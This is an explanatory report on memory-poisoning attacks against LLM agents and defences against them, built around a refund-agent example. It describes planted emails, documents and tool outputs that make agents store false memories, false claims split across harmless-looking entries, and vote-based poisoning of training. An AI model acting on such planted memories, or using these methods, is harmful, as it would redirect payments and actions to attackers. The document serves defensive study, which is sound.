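Dash and colleagues tested two open-source agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, on 3,240 cases in areas such as email, web browsing and file handling. Both agents ran on GPT-OSS-120B. In each case, the agent encountered one planted text during an ordinary task. The researchers then looked for the attacker's message in the agent's memory and, if they found it, asked the agent a related question in a new session.

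| | OpenClaw | HERMES |
|---|---|---|
| Agent stored the harmful entry | 34.25% | 66.67% |
| Stored entry influenced the later session | 17.40% | 64.70% |
| Both | about 5% | about 43% |

The study's headline attack success rate of 50.46% is the mean of the two rates in the first row, so it counts harmful entries that the agents stored, whether or not they acted on them. The last row multiplies the rate of storing entries by the rate of acting on them for each type of attack, then averages the results. It shows a large difference between the agents that isn't visible in the headline figure.

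Both agents used the same model, so the difference must come from how they handle memory. HERMES saves information more freely. It also copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, which in effect turns each entry into a standing instruction. OpenClaw sees an entry only if it decides to search its memory. The gap was widest for false statements that contained no command, which OpenClaw stored in 8.33% of cases and HERMES in 64.50%. Dash and colleagues observe that free saving and automatic loading also make memory useful on long tasks, so switching them off would sacrifice some of that usefulness.

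When the planted text was an email, web page or chat message, the researchers gave it to the agents in a block labelled as untrusted outside data. Real agents fetch such text with tools and may see no label, so the rates in deployment could be higher or lower.

### Entries that wait for the right request

Pulipaka and colleagues studied attacks in which text planted in a document makes an assistant store a false memory about its user. The memory has no effect until a later conversation touches on its subject. They paired documents such as news articles, legal filings and code with 700 attacker goals. Of these, 500 concerned what the assistant says or believes about the user, and 200 concerned actions it takes with tools.

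The 99.8% for GPT-5.5 is the storage rate for the first group, when the model wrote its own memories. The table covers the second group, which matters more for an agent that can send payments. It shows results for three of the six models on later requests related to the planted entry.

| Goals that involve actions | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | 91.5% | 88.5% | 6.5% |
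| Retrieved, once stored | 96% | 95% | 94% |
| Used, once retrieved | 79% | 80% | 60% |
| Product of the three | 69% | 67% | 4% |

Once the entry was in its prompt, the assistant took the attacker's intended action in 60% to 89% of these related tasks across all six models. When the researchers combined the stages, the success rate for such goals ranged from 3.0% to 66.0%, roughly the product of the stages' separate rates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the hardest to attack because it seldom stored the entry, although it used a stored entry more than half the time.

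On unrelated requests, retrieval fell to between 13% and 18%, and combined success to 5% or less. An entry about accidental damage is therefore likely to have no effect until somebody claims for accidental damage, so a shop that tests its agent only on other claims would probably miss it.

The attack's success rate depended on both the text used and the software around the model. A simpler attack from earlier work got GPT-5.5 to store 4.2% of the first group of memories, while text that Pulipaka and colleagues had improved by automated trial and error got it to store 99.8%. That rate fell to 75.0% when a separate program chose what to save, and it also fell when the team presented documents and memory tools to GPT-5.5 in the style of Claude or Gemini.

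The team took some attacks that had already worked in the main tests and repeated them on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the planted memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi did so in 22 of 25. These results show that the weakness exists in real products, but not how often a new attack would succeed, because the team reused only attacks that had worked before.

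Attackers can reach an office assistant's memory through its inbox. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, sent planted emails and calendar invitations to five kinds of memory agent, each running on four models. The agents stored about 98% of the attacks. The stored entries later changed the agents' behaviour about 60% of the time on average, for example by making an agent send a message to the wrong address. ExpeL, which treats its records of past attempts as examples rather than facts, was the least affected, with rates from 28% to 63%. The agents stored a standard prompt-injection text about as often as the other attacks, but it influenced later sessions in at most 16.7% of cases, mostly because the agents' searches rarely found it.

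### One planted text over many sessions

A real agent keeps working and writing new memories after an attack. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, tested what happens to the planted text as this work continues. They built runs of 3 to 60 tasks in office work, travel, banking and team chat. Usually they planted one text in a tool's output in the first session, then let the agent continue without further interference.

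The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems, in runs that stayed within one field of work. The researchers adapted the attack text to each system. "Stored" and "retrieved" include reworded and partial copies.

| Memory system | Stored the text | Later sessions that retrieved it | Later tasks that served the attacker | Runs with at least one such task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98% | 93% | 44% | 71% |
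| Graphiti | 100% | 31% | 9% | 30% |
| Letta | 96% | 72% | 46% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 77% | 72% | 21% | 40% |
| Memora | 99% | 93% | 30% | 67% |

Graphiti stored the planted text every time yet had the lowest rate of harmful tasks. It keeps a full record of each session, but its searches return short facts about how things are related, which often leave out the planted text. Mem0 stored the text least often, perhaps because it keeps only the facts it extracts from a session.

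Testing only the session in which the planted text arrives can understate the risk. With Graphiti, the agent did what the attacker wanted in 4.3% of those sessions, but in 30% of runs it did so at least once in a later session.

The planted text also spread, much as the false headphones entry did. In 37% to 63% of the sessions that retrieved planted content, depending on the system, at least some of it came from entries the agent had written or changed after the original attack.

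A well-filled memory weakens the attack, because the planted text competes with more entries in searches. In a harder test, where the runs mixed all four fields and the agent's memory already held about 48 harmless conversations, at most 5.3% of later tasks served the attacker, and none did with Letta. But the runs were long, so 45% of those with Memora still contained at least one such task. Similarly, a refund agent that handles hundreds of claims a day could lose money every week even if its error rate per claim is low.

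### Entries that are harmless alone

An attacker can also split a false claim across several entries. For example, one entry might name a second courier for the shop, and another might list the attacker's address as that courier's contact. Neither entry mentions refunds. But the shop's real rule is to refund a lost parcel once the courier confirms the loss, so the agent may accept a message from the attacker's address as confirmation.

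Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, tested such combinations along with two other designs. Their benchmark has 1,227 cases, which they ran on ten models, and it counts how often the agent's answer matches the one the attacker wanted. Without any defences, the average rates were:

| What the attacker plants | Corrupted answers |
|---|---|
| One openly false entry | 45.37% |
| Several entries that are harmful only together | 51.73% |
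| An entry that takes effect only in a certain situation | 76.72% |
| All cases | 62.55% |

With clean memories, the same agents gave the right answer 94.40% of the time. GPT-4o had the lowest overall corruption rate, at 54.67%, and the newer GPT-5 had the highest, at 66.87%, so a more capable model isn't necessarily harder to mislead. Planted text did more damage when it came from a tool's output or another agent than when it came from the user.

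To check that the combination caused the harm, Gao and colleagues removed entries and asked again. Let $\Delta_i$ be the change in the answer when they remove entry $i$ alone, and $\Delta_{ij}$ the change when they remove entries $i$ and $j$ together. The interaction between the two is

$$\Omega_{ij} = \Delta_i + \Delta_j - \Delta_{ij}.$$

If the attack needs both entries, removing either one stops it. Removing one entry or both then has an effect of 1, and $\Omega$ is 1. If the entries contribute separately, their effects add up and $\Omega$ is 0. The measured average was 0.176, which points to a moderate interaction. Removing all the planted pieces restored the correct answer in 88.9% of the corrupted cases.

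These attacks fail unless the agent retrieves every necessary entry at the same time. If an attack needs three entries and a search finds each independently with a probability of 80%, it finds all three only 51% of the time. But a reviewer who reads entries one by one is unlikely to catch the attack, because each entry, such as a courier's name or an address, looks like something the agent ought to know.

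### Why the rates can't be ranked

An earlier attack, MINJA, by Dong and colleagues (2025), reported success rates above 95% for storing entries and around 70% for changing later answers. It would be wrong to conclude that agents have become safer since then because Dash and colleagues report 50.46%, or more dangerous because Pulipaka and colleagues report 99.8%. The figures measure different things:

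| Study | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| MINJA | Above 95% | Entries stored, when the attacker can talk to the agent |
| Dash and colleagues | 50.46% | Entries stored, averaged over two agents |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | 99.8% | False beliefs about the user stored by one model |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | 60–89% | Intended actions on related requests, once the entry is in the prompt |
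| Gao and colleagues | 62.55% | Answers that match the attacker's target |
| Yang and colleagues | 9–46% | Later tasks in which the agent serves the attacker |

Suppose an agent stores 90% of planted entries, retrieves half of those it stored, and acts on 20% of those it retrieved. Studies of this agent could correctly report 90%, 20% or 9%, depending on whether they measured storage, action on retrieved entries, or action on all planted entries. The studies also differ in their models, their memory systems and how much effort went into the attack text. That effort alone raised the rate for GPT-5.5 from 4.2% to 99.8%.

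The papers also make different assumptions about the attacker. In MINJA, the attacker is an ordinary user of the agent. Torres and colleagues consider this unrealistic for a personal assistant, because the attacker would need the owner's login. Dash and colleagues exclude both attackers who act as users and memories that several users share. MINJA's assumption is quite realistic for a shop's refund agent, though, because anyone can open a claim and talk to the agent. If all sessions share one memory, what one customer plants can affect the next. Most of the 2026 results concern outsiders who can reach the agent only through a document or an email, so these results may understate the risk to such a shop.

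### Planting false knowledge with votes

An attacker who votes on a model's answers can't write the training data herself, but her requests influence what the model writes. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, showed that a user can get a model to state a falsehood some of the time, upvote it when it appears, and downvote the truth. If the provider then trains on the votes, the falsehood becomes more likely for everyone, including people who ask ordinary questions about the subject.

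In the main experiment, the team trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 pieces of feedback. Of these, 1,800 were ordinary and 200 promoted false claims, for example that an invented animal called a wag exists. When the model had to pick between two statements, it chose the false claim 5% of the time before training and 65% of the time afterwards. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a routine regression test would not have revealed the attack.

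The effect on open questions was much weaker. When someone asked what a wag was, the model mostly gave its old answer. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 pieces of feedback promoted the falsehood, it appeared in only 16% of open answers. Insecure programming habits were easier to plant, perhaps because the model could already write both secure and insecure code and the feedback only had to change which it produced more often. With 200 planted votes, the model left out a standard security check in 60% of its open-ended coding answers.

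Planted votes are in effect a shared bias that someone has created on purpose, and even a much larger number of honest votes may not offset them. In a test with false financial news, adding 100 planted votes to 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate at which the model chose the false headline from 34% to 73%. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the planted votes all push in one direction, while the ordinary votes concern other subjects and so don't offset them. For a refund agent, ten thousand honest ratings of delivery times would do little to counter a hundred false ones about accidental damage.

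The result rests on several assumptions about how the provider trains:

- The provider keeps the votes together with the whole conversation, including the request that produced the false answer.
- Nothing between the vote and the training removes suspicious feedback.
- Training uses the votes directly. The main method, KTO, does so while keeping the model close to its earlier version.

The researchers generated the feedback themselves and used models with about 7 billion weights, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. With DPO, another common training method, the reported effects were only 11% in forced choices and 5% in open answers. The researchers call this comparable to the main result, but it is considerably smaller. GPT-5 produced the attacker's sentence in 43% of attempts when given their requests. A strong model can therefore generate the material for such votes, but nobody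 trained GPT-5 on them, and the researchers couldn't test commercial providers' safeguards.

The experiment shows that votes can introduce false content into the weights of a small model whose training process is unprotected. It is unknown whether the same attack would work against a large provider.

### Attempts outside the laboratory

In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers described what they call AI recommendation poisoning in *Manipulating AI memory for profit*. Companies had placed hidden prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking a button sent the prompt to the visitor's own AI assistant, with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft counted more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies.

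Real businesses made these attempts, and their aim was ordinary marketing rather than theft. But a count of prompts doesn't show how many assistants stored the instruction, how many later recommended the company because of it, or whether anyone made a worse purchase as a result.

Security researchers have also shown that attacks work on commercial products. Dash and colleagues cite two reports from 2025, one on Google's Gemini and one on Amazon Bedrock, a service for building agents. In both cases, researchers attacked the system to expose the weakness, and neither report documents any victims.

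Criminals already carry out related attacks. Yang and colleagues cite a May 2026 report by the security company Socket about cryptocurrency-stealing software that its makers spread through 34 packages that programmers download. That number measures how widely the packages spread, not how many agents stored something false. Torres and colleagues mention a June 2026 case in which hackers took over Instagram accounts by tricking Meta's AI support chatbot into granting access. The harm to the account holders is proven, but the hackers misled the chatbot directly, and Torres and colleagues don't describe the case as memory poisoning.

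Public evidence of attempts and working demonstrations is therefore much stronger than evidence of losses caused by a planted memory, perhaps partly because such losses are hard to recognise. If the refund agent pays for a dropped pair of headphones because of a planted entry, the payment looks like any other that follows the rules in its memory, so the shop would have to notice that one of those rules didn't come from the shop.

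## Checking feedback before it takes effect

A planted entry about accidental damage and the genuine receipt rule look alike once they are in the refund agent's memory. The shop has a better chance of telling them apart before it stores them, while it still knows where each came from and can ask someone. It can run the quick checks first, so that it rejects feedback with an obvious fault before starting the slower ones.

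### The receipt rule in eight checks

After reversing the $180 payment, the reviewer comments, "we needed an itemised receipt for this one." From this the agent drafts a careless rule: when a customer claims a refund, ask for an itemised receipt. The shop checks the draft in this order:

1. Authenticate the source. The comment came through the review tool, where the reviewer had logged in. A customer's letter that begins "I am the refunds manager" would fail, because the shop goes by the channel a message arrived on and ignores what the message says about its sender.
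2. Confirm the source's authority on the matter. The reviewer may decide one claim but may not set refund policy, so the system sends the draft to the refunds manager. She confirms that there has been such a rule since Monday.
3. Fix the scope. The draft covers every refund. The manager limits it to claims of more than $150, for all customers.
4. Compare the rule with written policy and existing entries. The policy agrees with it, but a search finds an old entry that says never to ask regular customers for receipts. The manager says that the new rule replaces it.
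5. Seek corroboration. Two other reviewers have separately reversed similar payments since Monday. After the manager's answer this adds little. It would matter more for a lesson that nobody has the authority to settle, such as "this courier's tracking page runs a day late."
6. Replay past cases with and without the change. Of 200 recent claims, 60 were for more than $150, and 15 of those had no receipt. The agent's decision changes on exactly those 15. A reviewer reads them and finds two lost parcels that the courier had confirmed. The manager says that the courier's confirmation is enough, so the rule gains an exception.
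7. Release the change to a small share of cases. The agent applies the rule to a tenth of new claims. In the rest, a person handles any claim above $150 without a receipt.
8. Set an expiry date and a rollback point. The shop saves the previous version of the memory and sets a review date in six months. If nobody renews the rule by then, the agent refers such claims to a person.

The replay shows which decisions change, and someone who knows the policy has to judge those changes. Counting how often the agent matches past decisions isn't enough, because the shop paid all 15 of those claims under the old policy and a correct rule would decide each of them differently.

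The staged release also needs enough relevant cases. With the exception, the rule affects 13 claims in 200, so a trial on 100 claims would include about seven of them. If the rule goes wrong in 5% of the claims it affects, the trial has only a 30% chance ($1-0.95^7$) of including a mistake. The shop would need about 60 affected claims to raise that chance to 95%.

Existing systems carry out parts of this sequence. *Living-Harness Is an Interactive-Agent Evolver* (2026) describes five gates that an update must pass. They check its format, scope, evidence, agreement with fixed policies, and overlap with existing entries. According to the paper, these gates don't amount to full rollback or regression testing.

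### Which checks each destination needs

A preference that affects one customer doesn't need the same checks as a change to the weights. The table shows what a cautious operator would require.

| Destination | Who must approve | Evidence needed first | Release and rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| This session only | Someone entitled to decide this case | The facts of the case | Immediate; ends with the session |
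| One user's memory | The user, about her own preferences | A question to her if the scope is unclear | Immediate; she can edit or delete it |
| Shared memory | Whoever sets policy on the subject | Comparison with policy, and a replay on cases that would retrieve the entry | Small share first; expiry date; saved copy of the store |
| Standing instructions | Whoever sets policy for the whole agent | The same, with a replay on a random sample of all tasks | Small share first; expiry date; saved copy of the file |
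| Threshold | Whoever answers for the losses | Random audits, and a count of past decisions that would change | Small steps; record of the old number |
| Weights | Whoever answers for the whole model | A filter on every example, then tests on held-out cases and unrelated tasks | Small share of users; old weights ready to reload |

A change to standing instructions needs a broader replay than a change to memory because the agent reads the instructions in every session, including sessions on subjects they don't mention. To check a new threshold, the shop can use recorded scores to count how many claims the new limit would have sent to reviewers, without running the agent again. However, it won't know which of the unaudited payments were invalid.

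### Testing a lesson on the case it came from

Some systems test a lesson automatically before they store it. *Live-Evo* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that forecasts events such as sports results. The agent makes each forecast twice, once with its stored lessons and once without, and changes the weight of each lesson it used by the difference in Brier score. This score is the sum of the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened, so lower is better. After each batch, the agent takes the 30% of tasks on which it did worst with memory, writes a candidate lesson for each, and tries the task again with that lesson. It stores the lesson only if the score improves.

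The paper's text requires a "statistically significant improvement" at this point, but the published algorithm retries the same task only once, and the settings list a minimum gain of 0.05 in the Brier score. One attempt can't establish statistical significance. The agent has also just done badly on these tasks, partly through bad luck, so a second attempt will tend to go better even if the lesson is useless.

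Over ten weeks and 500 forecasts, Live-Evo improved the average score of GPT-4.1-mini from 0.19 to 0.14. With three other models, the improvement was only 3.0% to 4.5%. Zhang and colleagues removed several parts of the system to see what each contributed, and fixing the lessons' weights worsened the score to 0.17. They didn't remove the test before storage, so the results don't show whether that test helps. In their worked example, the agent is supposed to forecast an American football game, but its search results "confirm the game conclusion" and its reasoning mentions a 33–31 victory, so it may have seen the final score.

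*Mechanistic Attention Guidance for Agent Memory Refinement* (2026) also repeats the original task with the edited memory. If the agent still fails after a fixed number of attempts, the system restores the old version. This check is a sensible minimum, because a correction that doesn't fix the case that prompted it is probably wrong or incomplete. But it can't detect a lesson that is too broad, such as "refuse every refund", which would pass on the $180 claim.

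### Replaying other cases

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Past Is Prologue*, test updates on other tasks. Their controller, Janus, sits on top of an existing memory system and decides whether to accept each new version of the memory. It converts every version into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures the direction in which each update moves that list. If $z_t$ is the direction of the new update and $m_{t-1}$ a running average of earlier ones, Janus makes a comparison when

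$$\cos(z_t, m_{t-1}) < 0,$$

which means that the new update points away from the recent trend. It then runs the agent with the old and the new memory on up to 25 tasks and keeps the better version. Twelve tasks represent the range of past work, eight are ones where a change of memory previously changed whether the answer was right, and five are recent. In one comparison, the old memory got 58.3% right and the new one 25.0%, so Janus kept the old one.

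Across two models and two memory systems, Janus raised average accuracy by 2.7 to 4.6 points. Leaving out recent tasks hurt the results most, which suggests that a fixed replay set becomes less useful over time. Some of the gain may be due to chance, though. On a set of hard science questions, accuracy was 81.5% with 20 stored tasks in the comparison, but 76.9% with 25 and 78.5% with 50. Comparing more tasks shouldn't make the decisions worse, so the results probably vary by several points by chance.

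A small replay set can also miss the harm. If a change breaks one case in 100, a random sample of 25 cases has a 22% chance ($1-0.99^{25}$) of including at least one broken case. The shop can improve on this by choosing cases close to the edges of the rule, such as a claim of exactly $150, a claim of $151, a receipt that isn't itemised and an exchange instead of a refund. This works only for edges that somebody has thought of. The replay of 200 claims revealed the exception for lost parcels only because it happened to include two such claims.

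### Checks when the agent retrieves a lesson

A rule that passes every test can still become wrong within months. *MoM* (2026) points out that a relevant entry isn't necessarily valid, and its system withholds an entry when newer evidence contradicts or replaces it. In Pu and colleagues' system, a trained selector picks one stored correction for the task or skips memory altogether.

GitHub, the code-hosting company, makes its coding agents check each memory against the current code. *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) gives the example of a version number that must be the same in three files. The memory contains the rule, the reason for it, and the file and line where each copy of the number appears. Before using the memory, an agent looks up those lines. If they contradict the rule or no longer exist, the prompt encourages the agent to store a corrected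 version. If they support the rule and it is useful, the agent stores the memory again with a new date.

GitHub's documentation describes some other checks. Only the actions of people with permission to change a project's code can create shared facts about it, and agents can use those facts only within that project. The project's owners can review and delete them, and the system deletes any entry that goes unused for 28 days. Personal preferences, such as a liking for short comments, get a weaker check. The agent can't confirm them against the code, so it uses its "best judgment".

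GitHub tested the design by planting memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. It reports that the agents consistently noticed and corrected them, but doesn't give the number of cases. Memories with bad citations are also the easiest to catch, and a careful attacker would cite a real line that seems to support the false claim. In a live comparison, developers accepted 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes with memory and 83% without it. This difference shows the value of the whole memory system, but not how much the check contributed.

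A refund agent could check its memory entries the same way if each entry cited a paragraph of the shop's policy. The check would have caught the false entry about opened headphones, since no paragraph supports it. It would also help when the receipt limit rises to $200, as long as someone updates the policy document. Deleting unused entries after 28 days would work less well for the shop, because the agent may need a rule about Christmas returns only once a year.

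### Keeping the evidence for each rule

Sometimes there is no document to check a rule against, and only results can show whether it works. *Closing the Feedback Loop* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a group mostly at Amazon, calls managing such rules "insight governance". Its system keeps an evidence log for every rule, which records each case where the rule applied, the conditions, and whether it helped or hurt. New evidence never overwrites old evidence. When the results are consistently bad, the system retires the rule but keeps it with its log, so that it doesn't propose the same rule again and can reconsider it if conditions change. Further instructions, based on the logs, tell the agent which rule to prefer when two conflict and when to follow none.

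Cui and colleagues tested this on forecasts of whether five large American technology stocks would rise or fall over five days. The agent learned from data for 2013 to 2016, and they tested it on data for 2017.

| How the system managed its rules | Forecasts with the right direction |
|---|---|
| No rules | 51.2% |
| Kept every rule | 46.3% |
| Scored rules and rewrote them | 51.1% |
| Evidence logs, retirement and priorities | 56.5% |

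Keeping every rule made the agent worse than keeping none, which fits the earlier results on agents that store all their past runs. The full system gained about five points, but it added several features at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the logs. The test also covers one year of a mostly rising market and five stocks that tend to move together, so it contains fewer independent cases than forecasts.

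The idea still suits a shop. If a rule has helped in five cases and hurt in three, the operator can look at the three and may find that they all involve resellers. A single confidence score would show only that the rule had become less reliable. *MemGuard* (2026) likewise keeps the evidence from the first check attached to each memory, and marks lessons as provisional when it can't yet accept or reject them.

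### Information that can't grant permission

When a stored item reaches the prompt, it should come with its source. For example:

> The refunds manager said on 2 March that claims above $150 need an itemised receipt unless the courier has confirmed a loss. A customer wrote in a letter of 12 March that the shop covers accidental damage, but this is unconfirmed.

Written this way, the second item is a report of what someone said. The agent can mention it to a reviewer but has no reason to treat it as the shop's policy.

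But the label doesn't force the model to be careful. In experiments by Dash and colleagues and by Shao and colleagues, agents stored text labelled as untrusted, and often followed memories they had been told to treat only as references. An agent can also drop a label when it summarises its notes. A program outside the model therefore has to control whether the agent may act.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes such a program. When the agent stores something, the program records the channel it came from, and that channel alone determines how the item may be used. Text from outside can't authorise a consequential action, such as a payment. The agent's own notes can inform such an action, but only the user or a trusted tool can authorise it. Anything the agent derives from untrusted text stays untrusted, however official the new wording sounds.

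Suppose a customer's letter gives a new bank account for her refund, and the agent saves this as "refund account updated". When the agent later tries to pay, the program detects that the account number came from untrusted text. It allows the payment only if an authorised person approves it or two independent trusted sources confirm the number. Ten letters repeating the number don't count as confirmation. An approval names the tool, the account and the amount, and can be used only once.

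In Louck's tests on eight models, this defence let through no attacks that disguised the origin of a text, while other defences let through up to 68%. He designed both the defence and the benchmark, and the result depends on the program recording every channel correctly. The defence covers only actions, so a false memory can still distort what the agent tells a customer. It also doesn't help when a trusted source makes an honest mistake, as the reviewer who opened the wrong order did.

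A shop would have to change one part of the design by replacing the broad category of "the user" with rules on which subjects each person can decide. The person talking to a refund agent is usually the customer, who may authorise changes to her own account but not to the refund policy.

*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) cites work in which memory systems recorded permissions that nobody had granted, even in ordinary runs with no attack. For example, a system could record a manager's approval of one refund without a receipt as "manager allows refunds without receipts". The paper also explains why checking who gave an approval isn't enough. If the manager writes "pay it" and then "wait, don't", a summary might keep only the first message, which really did come from her. The paper's method gives the checking program all of the user's messages in their original order.

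*Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) studies such errors by comparing an agent's memory with a hidden record of who authorised what. One remedy it tests keeps a permission only if every source cited for it is valid and comes from someone allowed to grant it. Another rebuilds the memory from the full history at regular intervals. Allowing a longer memory gave no clear improvement in the paper's purchasing cases, because a system that receives only its last summary and the newest messages can't recover information it has already lost.

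### Filters that block too little or too much

Automated checks can let harmful lessons through or reject useful ones. Suppose the refund agent proposes 1,000 lessons, 20 of them harmful, and a filter catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly rejects 5% of the rest. It blocks 18 harmful lessons, misses 2, and rejects 49 useful ones, so nearly three quarters of the lessons it rejects are useful. The table shows researchers' measurements of real filters.

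| Filter | Harmful text it missed | Legitimate text it blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of wording before storage | All 360 false memories | 109 of 124,462 conversation rounds |
| Strong preference for trusted channels | 8.8% of retrieved text was still false, down from 20.0% | All the evidence for 120 questions, when it came through an untrusted channel |
| Trust score, with GPT-4o-mini | None stored | All 23 candidates rejected, legitimate ones included |
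| Trust score, with Gemini 2.0 Flash | 54 planted entries stored | Not reported separately |
| Model that rechecks memories at retrieval | Not tested | 2.2% of the memories it judged |

The first two rows come from *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026), which tests a memory product made by Karunanidhi's own company. The screening caught 83% of hidden instructions in another test, but the false memories contained no instructions. One listed 15 playlists for a user who had 20, and no filter can detect that error from the wording alone.

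The product also ranks memories by adding up similarity to the question and trust in the channel, among other things. With weights $w_s$ for similarity and $w_t$ for trust, and a difference in trust of 0.7, an untrusted text still ranks above a trusted one if its advantage in similarity exceeds

$$\frac{0.7\,w_t}{w_s}.$$

With the product's original weights of 0.60 and 0.15, the limit is 0.175. The false memories copied the wording of the questions and gained 0.32, so the preference for trusted text made no detectable difference. Weights of 0.45 and 0.35 raise the limit to 0.544, and accuracy under attack recovered from 30.0% to 47.5%. But when the true answers arrived through an untrusted channel, the same weights cut accuracy from 85.8% to 4.2%. This would badly hurt a refund agent, whose receipts and photographs all come from customers. Karunanidhi suggests capping the share of retrieved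 text that may be untrusted, but hasn't yet tested this.

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested a guard that gave each candidate memory a trust score from 0 to 1, based on whether its code was safe, whether it was relevant and whether the answer was right. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the guard stored 82 of 151 candidates and scored all 82 at 1.0, so no threshold could have separated the 54 planted entries from the other 28. In each run the same model served as agent and guard, so the guard was likely to accept an argument that the agent had accepted. A different model might make different mistakes, but checking entries against a database that identifies each patient would be more reliable than using either model.

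Sunil and colleagues also repeated MINJA, the attack in which an ordinary user plants entries by talking to the agent, under more realistic conditions. With an empty memory, the attack made the agent use the wrong patient's records in 62% of attempts with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama-3.1-8B. When the memory already held six legitimate entries, two of them about the same patient, the rates fell to 7% and 0%. They rose to 38% and 27% when the agent retrieved ten entries instead of three and the attacker planted more text. These results, from one pair of patients and two small models, suggest that correct entries on the same subject offer some protection. A shop whose memory contains nothing about accidental damage would lack that protection on that subject.

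Checks can discard good memories even when nobody is attacking the agent. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four defences on ordinary conversations. One of them asked a model whether each retrieved memory looked trustworthy, without showing it the question or the original conversation. It dropped only 2.2% of the memories it judged, but the agent retrieves ten memories per question, so 14.9% of questions lost at least one. In a blind check of 50 dropped memories, the content justified dropping only two. The agent's accuracy didn't measurably fall, probably because the remaining memories were usually enough. But a refund decision can depend on a single rule, and losing that rule would matter more. A shop could therefore send rejected lessons to a person instead of deleting them.

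These filters all check one item at a time, so they will tend to miss entries that are harmful only in combination. Torres and colleagues point out that an existing defence, which flags memories whose reasoning conflicts with that of other memories, doesn't work for stored facts, because a courier's name or address contains no reasoning to compare. A check at the moment of payment has a better chance of catching these combinations, because it verifies where the courier's confirmation came from, regardless of how harmless each entry looked.

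### Correcting at once or testing first

All of this takes time, and the agent keeps making the mistake in the meantime. AWS's *AGENTREL05-BP02 Facilitate reliable adaptation through evaluation-driven improvement cycles* still recommends that operators collect feedback, test changes to prompts and settings offline against examples of good work, and release them gradually. It warns against agents that change themselves while running, because noisy feedback can make them worse and one bad update can affect every copy of the agent. AWS offers no measurements and sells the evaluation service it recommends, but the experiments on stored errors support its concern.

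The advice is less convincing for changes with a small reach. If a user says that she now prefers coffee, testing the change for two weeks before applying it would give her the wrong drink during that time. If the change is a mistake, the worst likely result is that she has to correct the agent again.

While the shop tests a shared rule, it can immediately put a temporary hold on the claims the rule covers and send them to a person for review. Suppose it receives 20 claims a day above $150 without a receipt, averaging $180, and 10% are invalid. Paying them all would lose $360 a day. Reviewing them all would cost $180 a day at $9 each, so the hold saves money if reviewers catch more than half of the invalid claims. Over two weeks of testing, it would save up to $2,520.

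The hold is safer than applying the draft rule immediately, because a person still reviews each claim and can pay a customer whose parcel really was lost. A temporary order to refuse such claims would be just as quick but lack that protection. The hold needs an end date, or holds will pile up until reviewers approve claims out of habit.

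## Audit trails, ownership of overrides and re-testing

The receipt rule has passed its checks, and the refund agent now applies it to every claim above $150. In a few months, the reviewer who prompted the rule may have left, and a customer may ask why she got no refund. To answer her, the shop has to know who made each decision, on what evidence, and which version of the agent handled her claim. It also has to know whether the results of its pre-launch tests still apply to the agent it is running.

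### Who decides, who approves and who maintains

A lasting change involves four roles:

- The overrider decides one case. The reviewer had the authority to reverse the $180 payment, and that authority ended with the claim.
- The approver decides whether the lesson should govern later cases. For the receipt rule, this was the refunds manager.
- The maintainer looks after the change once it is in use. She corrects it when policy changes, answers questions about it, and renews or retires it when it expires.
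- The organisation answers for the effects. If the agent wrongly refuses a customer, the shop owes her the money, whoever wrote the rule.

In a small team, one person may hold the first three roles. Recording them separately is still worthwhile, because a reviewer who approves her own override can turn a single mistake into policy without anyone else noticing.

Organizations are most likely to leave the maintainer's role empty, because nothing goes wrong immediately when they do. Suppose a reviewer stores the entry "no receipts needed from Hollis Audio" because the firm sends a monthly statement listing every purchase. She leaves the company in May. In June the firm stops sending statements, but the agent keeps paying its claims. The reminder that the entry is about to expire goes to her closed mailbox. A colleague who finds the entry doesn't know about the statements, so she can't judge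 whether the exception still makes sense. She leaves it in place because deleting it might break a promise to a good customer.

The shop could prevent this by assigning each entry to a role, such as refunds policy lead, and recording who holds that role. When someone leaves, a program lists everything she maintains, and her manager reassigns it before closing her account. If an entry has no maintainer, the agent refers any claim that entry covers to a person.

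*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that companies often point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. IAPP says the real evidence is a named reviewer, the reviewer's authority to decide, the event that triggers intervention, the route for escalating a problem, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

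### A record for the $180 reversal

The shop could keep this record of the reversal and the rule that came out of it:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | Claim 4417, headphones, $180 |
| Agent's decision | Paid on 26 February; estimated risk 6%, threshold 10% |
| Human decision | Reversed on 27 February by reviewer 12 |
| Reason | No itemised receipt, which the shop has required above $150 since 23 February |
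| Evidence | The order she opened, the customer's card slip, paragraph 4.2 of the refund policy |
| Scope | All customers, claims above $150, unless the courier has confirmed a loss |
| Destination | Shared memory, entry 212, version 1; replaces entry 87 |
| Approver | Refunds manager, 2 March |
| Maintainer | Refunds policy lead |
| System version | Model, standing instructions, memory and threshold as of 26 February |
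| Expiry | 2 September; after that, refer these claims to a person |
| Rollback point | Copy of the memory saved on 1 March |

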